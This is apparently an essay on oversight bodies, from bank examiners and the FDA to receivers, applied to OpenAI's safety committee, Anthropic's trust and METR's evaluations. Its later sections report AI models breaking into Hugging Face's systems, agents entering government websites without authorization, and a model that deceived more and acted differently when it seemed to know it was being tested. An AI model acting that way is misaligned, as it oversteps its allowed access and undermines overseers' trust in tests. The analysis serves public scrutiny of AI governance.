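Bank examiners were very good at identifying banks close to failure but slower to recognize the risk of rapid growth. A year before failure, a model using examiners' ratings ranked a failing bank as riskier than a surviving one 96 percent of the time. Four to five years before failure, it did so 66 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for a model using the bank's loan growth.

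Examiners also help produce the signal that triggers a closure. According to Correia and colleagues, closures generally follow a fall in a bank's reported capital, but examiners often make the bank correct its reports. Corrections after inspections account for up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital over their last five years. A supervisor that doesn't want to close a bank can therefore avoid finding its losses. An AI safety body that runs its own tests could similarly avoid setting off a trigger, or set one off deliberately.

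Delaying intervention in distressed banks can help the economy for a while. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares American states during the savings-and-loan crisis and finds that those with more forbearance had more lending and real estate activity at first, but deeper slumps after forbearance ended in 1989. By its estimates, stricter policy could have avoided the recession of 1990 and 1991. That is a very large effect for one policy, and the comparison relies on the spread of a type of bank charter in the 1800s to isolate the effect of forbearance in the 1980s. In some models, such as the one in *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution*, the fastest intervention is not the best.

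### How often a drug regulator should be wrong

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a veto from the start, because companies cannot sell a new drug until the agency accepts their trial results. By convention, a trial must be strict enough that a useless drug has only a 2.5 percent chance of passing.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how high a chance of approving an ineffective drug the regulator should accept for different diseases. The best figure was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has no good treatment, and between 1.2 and 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. By this calculation, the usual standard of 2.5 percent was much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

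Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier version. Let *c*₁ be the harm per patient from approving a useless drug with side effects, and *c*₂ the harm per patient from rejecting a drug that works. They set *c*₁ at 0.07 for every disease, based on the harm that medical treatment causes in the United States. They based *c*₂ on the deaths and disability that each disease causes, on a scale where 1 is death.

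Suppose a trial is large enough that a drug that works would, on average, beat the placebo by *μ* standard errors. If half of all the drugs that reach this stage work, the regulator does the least expected harm by approving those that score above

*μ*/2 + ln(*c*₁/*c*₂)/*μ*.

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the second term is zero and the cutoff lies halfway between the average scores of useless and effective drugs. If rejecting a good drug is worse, the cutoff falls. For pancreatic cancer, *c*₂ is ten times *c*₁. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes *μ* about 2.8 and the cutoff about 0.6. A useless drug would score above this cutoff 28 percent of the time.

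The method also sets the trial's size. A larger trial makes mistakes less likely, but it exposes more patients to a drug that may be useless and delays the drug if it works.

| Disease | Harm from rejecting a drug that works | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
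| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 1.1% |

The 2.5 percent standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the 2015 version and too lax for the other 5. A regulator that was simply timid would have been too strict for all of them. The problem is applying one standard to very different diseases. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that the standard came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does not lead to a patient's death.

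The count of 20 depends heavily on assuming that half of the drugs work. If only one in ten did, and the trials stayed the same size, the formula would give a best figure of about 8 percent for pancreatic cancer. The usual standard would then be too strict for only about 7 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the rest, including heart disease. The case for leniency is therefore much stronger for the deadliest diseases than for the others. UCLA Anderson Review describes a more detailed model by other researchers, with 14 factors that vary by disease.

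FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that the FDA is cautious because people who die from a bad drug get into the newspapers, while those who die waiting for a good one lie in "an invisible graveyard." Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* quotes a former FDA commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, who could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, though hearings criticizing its approvals were too frequent to count. Both articles argue for faster approval, and neither measures how much the incentive to be cautious changes decisions, but Schmidt's complaint is consistent with Tetlock and Boettger's laboratory findings.

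The FDA has recently become more lenient. It used to expect two successful trials, though since 1997 it has been able to accept one with supporting evidence. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) explains why a single trial is now the normal requirement. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the 2.5 percent standard, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. But a good drug with a 90 percent chance of passing each trial would fail at least one of the two 19 percent of the time.

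The FDA's accelerated approval program also requires less evidence at first. ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) discusses the program in light of recent controversies, including one over a treatment after which several children died. If such deaths lead to hearings, the FDA may become more cautious again. It already had the legal power to accept one trial, so its move to doing so reflects how its leaders used their discretion. An authority chosen for its caution is therefore likely to become more or less cautious as its leaders change.

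The calculation for drugs suggests that an AI safety body should not apply one cutoff to every release either. If two models are equally dangerous, one that could speed up the treatment of a deadly disease deserves a more tolerant standard than one that makes slightly better advertisements. The body would need to estimate what users lose by waiting, which is harder than obtaining mortality statistics.

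### States that took over school districts

States have taken over school districts with persistently low test scores or bad finances, removing the powers of the elected local boards that normally run the schools. The state then has to run the schools itself, whereas a bank examiner or drug regulator can refuse permission without running a bank or making a drug.

In *Evaluating Education Governance*, Schueler and Bleiberg (2022) tracked every school district takeover in the country from the late 1980s to 2016. They measured the effect on learning with test scores from before and after the 35 takeovers between 2010–11 and 2015–16, and found no evidence that students did better. English scores tended to fall in the first years, and takeovers worked least well in districts that started with higher scores.

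States choose which districts to take over, so this is weaker evidence than the rotation of bank examiners. A district already in decline might have got worse under its own board too, which would make the state look less competent than it was. But a later study by Schueler tracked results for longer and found much the same. It covered 45 takeovers from 2010 to 2018, and if anything scores slipped slightly afterward, according to Spill's *Can states run schools better than local boards?*. The Jacksonville Public Education Fund's *When State Control Steps In* reports that gains remained rare even nearly a decade after a takeover.

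State takeovers may fail to improve struggling schools partly because little changes in the classroom, where the same teachers go on teaching the same children. Chalkbeat's *Struggling schools don't get a boost from state takeovers, study shows* reports that districts generally had about the same class sizes, spending per student and number of charter schools as before. A state official who replaces a school board knows the district's test scores but may have no better idea than the board of how to raise them.

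States that took over school districts did better with the districts' finances. Lyon, Bleiberg and Schueler (2022), in *Does Centralization Promote Fiscal Health?*, studied 104 takeovers from 1990 to 2019. After five years, annual spending had risen by about $2,000 per pupil and the districts' finances had improved. Most of the extra money came from the states and went to employee benefits and paying off debt. Chalkbeat's report of unchanged spending covers a smaller, later group of takeovers. The improvement may show little about the states' financial skill, because a state had a reason to pay a district's debts once it was responsible for them, and it could have sent the same money to the old board.

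Some takeovers went better than the average. Massachusetts took over the Lawrence school district, and students there made early gains that they largely kept. The state then tried to repeat the success in three other places. It succeeded in Springfield, where state and local officials shared authority, but not in Holyoke or Southbridge. Lawrence also kept some decisions local. Shared power is a plausible reason for the successes, since local staff know things about their schools that state officials do not, but four districts are too few to prove it.

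### Flint's emergency managers

In late 2011 the governor of Michigan put an emergency manager in charge of Flint, a poor industrial city that could not balance its budget. The manager took over the powers of the mayor and city council. Four people held the post over the next three and a half years. Their main task was to repair the city's finances, and they answered to the state government, not to the residents.

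In April 2014, Flint stopped buying treated water from Detroit and switched to the Flint River to save money while it waited for a new pipeline. State environmental officials wrongly told the city's water plant that it did not yet need to treat the water to prevent pipe corrosion. Lead from the pipes got into the water. That October, General Motors stopped using the water at its engine plant because it corroded metal parts.

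In March 2015 Flint's city council voted to go back to Detroit's water. The emergency manager, Gerald Ambrose, refused, saying it would cost more than $12 million a year. The city didn't switch back until October, after a local pediatrician showed that lead levels in children's blood had risen. An outbreak of Legionnaires' disease during the same period killed at least 12 people.

The Flint Water Advisory Task Force, an independent body appointed by Michigan's governor, published its final report in March 2016. It concluded that the emergency managers, not the city's elected officials, had decided to use the Flint River. It also found that managers appointed to repair a city's finances often lack the expertise for the rest of the city's work. But it placed the main responsibility on the state's environmental department, which was supposed to have that expertise.

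Ambrose's refusal to return Flint to Detroit's water was a missed stop, and bias and poor information both contributed to it. He had a strong reason to consider the cost of Detroit's water and less reason to consider a health risk that would never appear in the budget. He also relied on a regulator that was wrong. Better values alone might not have changed his decision, since officials were telling him that the water met the legal standards. The residents who complained about its color and smell had better evidence, but the transfer of power had removed the council's ability to act on it. Although a financial problem triggered the transfer, it also covered decisions about public health.

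The task force could read emails and question officials, so its report is good evidence of who decided what and what they had been told. But it is poor evidence about emergency managers in general, because governments appoint such task forces after something has gone wrong. Michigan sent emergency managers to other cities too. Elected councils have also made bad decisions about water, so finding out whether emergency managers usually neglect public health would require comparing all the cities that had them with similar cities that kept their own governments.

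### The receiver in California's prisons

In 2005 Thelton Henderson, a federal judge in California, found that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six to seven days because of bad medical care in the state's prisons. The state had promised improvements but failed to deliver them. In 2006 Henderson transferred control of prison medical care to a *receiver*, an official who runs an organization on a court's behalf. The first receiver was Robert Sillen, who had managed Santa Clara County's public hospitals.

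As receiver, Sillen could hire and dismiss staff, set their pay and sign contracts. He answered to the judge, who was much more concerned with whether care met constitutional standards than with what it cost. He was therefore biased toward spending by design, because the state had been biased against it.

Sillen's expertise did not quickly improve care. Reviews of deaths in 2006 and 2007 found that one death every five to six days was preventable or possibly preventable. This category is broader than needless deaths, so the figure does not mean that care got worse. In January 2008 Henderson replaced Sillen with Clark Kelso, a law professor and experienced government manager, partly in the hope of better cooperation with the state. That year Kelso asked for $8 billion to build medical facilities. The state refused to pay and later asked the court to end the receivership.

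The prisons also held nearly twice as many people as they had room for, and the receiver had no power to release anyone. A separate panel of judges ordered the state to reduce the number of prisoners, and the Supreme Court upheld that order in 2011. An expert in charge of the clinics still depended on others to provide money and limit the number of patients.

In 2015 Kelso began returning medical care to the state one prison at a time, once each had shown that it could provide adequate care. The transfer back thus had its own trigger, based on the recipient's inspections. The receivership was still running in 2025, almost twenty years after it began, and that year another federal judge chose a receiver for the prisons' mental health care. The slow return of control could mean that the state was still not competent to run the system, or that a recipient who judges when to give up control will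 tend to keep it.

Comparing the two takeovers does not show that experts do better than cost-cutters, because the California receiver also had a judge's backing, far more money and many more years, and any of these could explain a better result. The improvement in California is also hard to credit to the receiver, because the court-ordered fall in the number of prisoners would have made medical care easier to provide whoever was in charge.

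## Boards and committees inside AI companies

The receiver in California's prisons could turn to a federal judge when the state resisted him, but a safety committee inside an AI company can rely only on the company's own rules and its promises to outsiders. OpenAI made such promises in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions that included strong powers for the foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

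### What OpenAI promised

The memorandum with the California Attorney General lets the committee halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Unlike a creditor with a covenant, the committee can therefore act without waiting for a trigger, so a developer gains less by keeping a model's test scores just below a threshold.

The memorandum also provides for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions it covers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates who consider the restructuring a loss for the public.

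The rule that only OpenAI's mission counts in safety decisions applies to both the company's board and the committee. If everyone followed it perfectly, the board and the committee would share the same values, and the committee would only provide a second opinion. The committee matters more if some directors find the rule hard to follow. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that three of the committee's four members in late 2025 also sat on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

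The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings. He also receives the information its directors regularly receive and anything else they learn about safety. He is therefore as well informed as the directors but less so than the engineers, and a warning that never reaches the board may not reach him either.

The company must also give the foundation the staff, AI models and technical help it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The prison receiver had no such right. But nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board in early September 2026, by Not For Private Gain's count. A committee that wanted more staff than the company was willing to lend would have had to appeal to a board made up mostly of the company's own directors.

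The foundation must tell the Attorney General before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. It does not need the Attorney General's consent, but the notice requirement makes it harder to weaken the committee quietly after an unwelcome decision.

### Two formal requests for delay

Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings are confidential. But in May 2026 he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. "Many other times," it had asked for information or data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He added that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, found the news encouraging but noted that the dates of the requests and the reasons for them remain secret.

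The committee's current authority dates from September 2024, so the two formal requests came within about twenty months. Nobody can work out how strict the committee is without knowing how many models it reviewed, and even the full count would leave much uncertainty. If there were 20 models, a committee that delays one in twenty on average would make exactly two requests 19 percent of the time, and a committee that delays four in twenty would do so 14 percent of the time.

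The informal delays reveal more about competence. A committee that asks for missing data understands the evidence well enough to notice a gap, and is willing to make the company wait. But if these delays were frequent, the company was often sending the committee less than it needed.

The lack of pushback may mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee asks only for delays the company would accept anyway. Kolter was testifying under oath, but he was describing his own committee's performance.

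### What the committee knew before July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had noticed unusual behavior as early as May but had not understood it. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to the running test but advised that stopping it "was not required." After a server crashed on July 4, the company made a repair and resumed testing three days later.

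Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these warnings. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, it may have failed to stop them when it should have, perhaps out of deference to the company. If nobody told it, it had no decision to make, and its weakness was a lack of information. The company itself took a week to realize that its models were responsible for the break-in, so even a full right to the directors' information would not have helped the committee during that week.

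The incident also happened during testing, and a veto over releases comes too late to prevent harm a model does at that stage. The committee also oversees safety practices during development, and its approval right may cover dangerous tests, but outsiders can't check whether it does without seeing the contract.

Not For Private Gain also argues that the committee lacks capacity. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation hired its first full-time staff in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations, and had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization."

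The complaint has limits, because company employees could be assisting the committee without any public announcement, as the memorandum allows, and the members have relevant expertise. Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and in late 2025 the committee also included Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command. But even experts need time to examine a model, and part-time directors without staff would have to rely on the company's account of its own tests. The company's managers would then keep real authority over most releases.

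The number of people inside the company who do that testing is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, the committee lost part of its main source of evidence in the same month as the Hugging Face incident.

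### Christiano's appointment and the dismissed researchers

OpenAI had already said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. But Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI had not answered journalists' questions about his position, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (凤凰网, 2026).

The foundation made a more substantial change on September 9, when it appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led research at OpenAI until 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the company's board too, but according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer there. He therefore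 appears to be the second foundation-only director OpenAI had promised to have by late October.

Christiano brings expertise to the committee but not much time. He is still a government adviser, and in that job he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. The announcement did not mention any new staff for the committee.

Christiano's beliefs may matter as much as his skill. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that there was now "a meaningful risk" of people irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. His beliefs would be biased only if the evidence supports a lower estimate, and people in the field disagree about whether it does. He has one vote, so he has to persuade his colleagues before the committee will stop anything.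 In Che and Kartik's model, a pessimist is useful in that position.

The committee also depends on employees who will bring it bad news. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Two had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident and the third on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies, they warned that the way the company had handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI accused the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, the Associated Press reported that month. Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who are afraid to speak will tell the committee less.

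### Who held Astra back

OpenAI slowed or stopped its own work several times in August and September 2026, and these decisions received far more publicity than anything the committee had done. The company based them on its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough, or on similar internal standards. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his delegate decides.

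On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the highest cybersecurity risk level in its framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. No earlier OpenAI model had reached it. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

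OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on August 18. The company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It cited Astra's test results and the Hugging Face incident as reasons. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, the company had concluded by September 1 that Astra was at the critical level but that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra a few days later and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

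All three announcements present these decisions as the company's own, and none mentions the committee. Altman defended the pause publicly, writing that OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). According to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026), the pause may have been the first time a leading AI company slowed down because of what its own model could do.

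Crossing the threshold triggered stricter rules for OpenAI but did not transfer control to anyone. OpenAI had to write many of those rules as it went along, and it judged for itself when it had met them. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had planned to update its framework, which set no safeguards for the critical level, before any model reached that level, but had not done so. The coalition also reads the framework as having called for a stop to further development at that level. OpenAI paused only part of the work, and it restarted its largest training run four days before announcing that Astra had crossed the threshold.

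A committee with independent judgment is most useful in cases like this, which the rules don't cover. The committee's approval right suggests that Astra's release needed its consent, and the Chinese news site ifeng.com reported that it has the final say over new models, including Astra. It is not public whether the committee examined the improvised safeguards closely or simply accepted the company's assurances.

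On September 28, OpenAI withheld its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns its researchers had raised (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had done poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after its AI agents entered government websites without authorization. It was the second such pause in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*).

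News outlets described OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 differently. The Associated Press called it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had "chosen not to release" the model. Both descriptions fit Jackson's account, in which OpenAI dropped the planned October release but will build later versions on the same underlying model.

| Decision | Who described it in public | Reason given | Committee's known role |
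|---|---|---|---|
| Two delays before May 2026 | Kolter, in court | None | Requested both |
| Slower work on Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI and Altman | Possible critical cyber abilities and the July incident | None |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Sufficient safeguards | Could have stopped it but did not |
| Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's head of safety systems | Poor results on alignment tests | None |

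On the public evidence, the company's management made both Astra decisions. In August, the company reacted to the model's capabilities and released the model once satisfied with the safeguards. In September, it reacted to the model's behavior. Behavior depends more on the developer's effort than capabilities do, so withholding GPT-6.1 gave OpenAI's staff a clearer reason to improve their work.

The September decision is also stronger evidence of caution, because OpenAI had more to lose. It announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson reported that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson thought the decision was probably right but objected that a private company had made it. A company under this much commercial pressure might decide differently next time, and its competitors might not hold back at all.

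The committee could have influenced both decisions without doing anything visible. OpenAI's managers may have held models back because they expected the committee to object, much as Lohmann's central banker gives way before the government overrides him. But they had other reasons to be careful that summer, including the Hugging Face incident and the prospect of selling shares to the public. Because these pressures coincided, outsiders can't tell how much the committee contributed.

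### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

The board had the formal right to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last. The friction that Rogoff expects an institution to create lasted four days. The board was in much the same position as Hart and Moore's lender, who has to settle with an entrepreneur the firm cannot do without. An AI company depends on its researchers and on investors who will pay for its computers. If they side with the chief executive, a board that insists on removing him may be left in charge of a much weaker company.

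The episode is weaker evidence about halting a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, though people still disagree about what happened. Delaying a release also affects employees much less than replacing their chief executive, because they may have to wait a few weeks but keep their leader and their jobs. This may be one reason Kolter's committee met no resistance to its delays.

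Employees could also protect a committee that wanted to order a halt. The dismissed researchers mention a petition, Pacing the Frontier, that 394 OpenAI employees signed, and researchers' concerns led the company to withhold GPT-6.1. The real authority that employees showed in 2023 could therefore work for or against a halt. Their support would be harder to keep during a long halt shortly before a stock market listing, because employees who own shares would have more to lose.

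The foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors. It has reason to use that power sparingly, because removing them could provoke the same kind of revolt. A committee that can only delay one model has less power, but it can probably use that power more often.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which became publicly traded in November 2026, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors.

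The trustees can therefore choose a majority of the board, but they have no evident say over whether Anthropic releases a particular model. If they thought a model due out next week was too dangerous, they could try to persuade the directors, or replace some of them and hope the new ones acted in time. The directors may not have the final say either. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who does. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told him he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board.

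Trustees under this arrangement need a different kind of competence. They must be able to recognize directors who will ask the right questions about a cybersecurity test, but they do not have to interpret the test themselves. Creditors face a similar task when they hire a new chief executive, but a director's poor judgment about safety may take much longer to show than a chief executive's losses.

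Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped choose the first trustees, and they may have picked people who will protect the company's mission or people who are reluctant to oppose the founders. Changing the structure requires several parties to agree, which protects the trustees from a company that dislikes their choices but would also make a bad arrangement hard to undo.

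Anthropic's directors also have different duties from OpenAI's. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they must balance shareholders' interests against the company's mission and the interests of the people it affects. Even a director whom the trustees chose for caution must therefore give shareholders some weight in safety decisions. On paper, OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission does more to correct a developer's bias of values.

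In August 2026, a few days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios. But OpenAI had just had a more serious incident and was preparing a model that it thought might be at the critical level. The companies' different responses are therefore weak evidence about whether a committee works better than a trust.

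### Caution, deference or neither

The record does not show that OpenAI's committee is unduly cautious. Its only known stops are delays, and nothing public suggests that any of them was needless. The committee does not always defer, either, since it has made two formal requests. The record is consistent with almost any level of caution between those extremes.

A decision that the company openly opposed would be better evidence of independence, but Kolter described none. His testimony is equally consistent with a strong committee whose authority the company accepts and a weak one that asks only for small concessions.

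The release of GPT-6 Astra may be one that the committee should have stopped. OpenAI's tests before the release found it to be the company's "most aligned model to date." Later that month, according to Jackson, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so the result may not predict what it would do in real use. The result also doesn't show that the release was a mistake, because the model's benefits and safeguards matter too. But if the committee saw only the company's results before the release, it had much less reason to object than it would have had three weeks later.

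The argument that the committee is poorly equipped is stronger than the argument that it is deferential. Its members work part-time, it has no known staff, and it gets much of its information from the company. Christiano's appointment adds expertise but does little about these problems. However, the evidence that the committee is poorly equipped comes largely from critics of the restructuring, and OpenAI could weaken the argument considerably by publishing what support the committee receives.

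Confidentiality makes a committee's decisions harder to judge than those of creditors. But while a firm that creditors have broken up doesn't return, a model that a committee delays is usually released later. People who know why the committee objected can then check what the company changed in the meantime. If the safeguards improved a great deal, the delay was probably worthwhile. If nothing changed, the delay may have been needless, or the committee may have given way.

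Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." OpenAI's memorandum requires a public report every year, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose in it when and how the committee delayed releases and what resources the committee has. Some reasons for a delay may have to stay secret because publishing them would help attackers, but the number of models the committee has reviewed would not need to be secret.

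## Evaluators, auditors and governments with a say over AI releases

Outsiders can also influence whether an AI company releases a model. Evaluators and auditors examine the company and report what they find, but the company still decides. Governments can sometimes restrict a model against the company's wishes.

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It has no authority over any company's releases. Its influence comes from its published work, which depends on what a company shows it and lets it publish.

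Anthropic shared much more information with METR as 2026 went on. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

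METR staff then worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

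Readers cannot fully check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could redact anything not already public and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. That right prevents a company from secretly withholding the basis for a conclusion, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published evidence is also uncertain. On Anthropic's own index of model capabilities, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from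 1.1 to 2.9.

The access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. Although not false, the public wording left out how close the estimate was to two, which readers could not have known without the private version.

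Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress accelerated by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic had the same data and could have reached that view alone.

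METR does not seem to lean strongly toward alarm. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey, but in August METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which would have surprised a more pessimistic evaluator less.

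### Whether METR can afford to disagree

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can end the evaluator METR's access whenever it likes. METR has about 35 employees and has disclosed that some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It takes no cash from those companies but accepts free use of their models, for which they would otherwise charge. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a foundation whose main backers have invested in Anthropic.

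The best evidence against METR being biased toward Anthropic is its record of criticizing the company. METR told the public that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, and it criticized two of Anthropic's risk reports. It also has other funding, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR can survive without Anthropic's free computing, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to study the company's unreleased models.

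Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in a developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence will be the hardest of these to achieve for an evaluator that needs the developer's offices, equipment and data. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Having several evaluators lets them check one another's findings, but it also makes it easier for the company to drop the most critical one.

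The complaint about staffing is partly right, since more hours would help METR, but they would not guarantee a timely warning. Two and a half people working 40 hours a week for eleven weeks put in about 1,100 hours on one question. Examiners at Washington Mutual averaged about 7,000 hours every eleven weeks, and supervisors still acted late.

Small teams can find flaws that a company's own staff have missed. In March 2026 a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which METR published in October, also revealed new ones. A short visit is better suited to finding a flaw in a defined system than to judging whether an entire company is safe. Such visits also depend on the developer's cooperation. METR acknowledged after a 2025 review of Anthropic that its methods would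 not hold up against a developer who tried to game them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on what a company's employees feel free to tell them. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published its findings in late August 2026. In October OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

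OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust unrelated to safety concerns. It did not describe the alleged violations.

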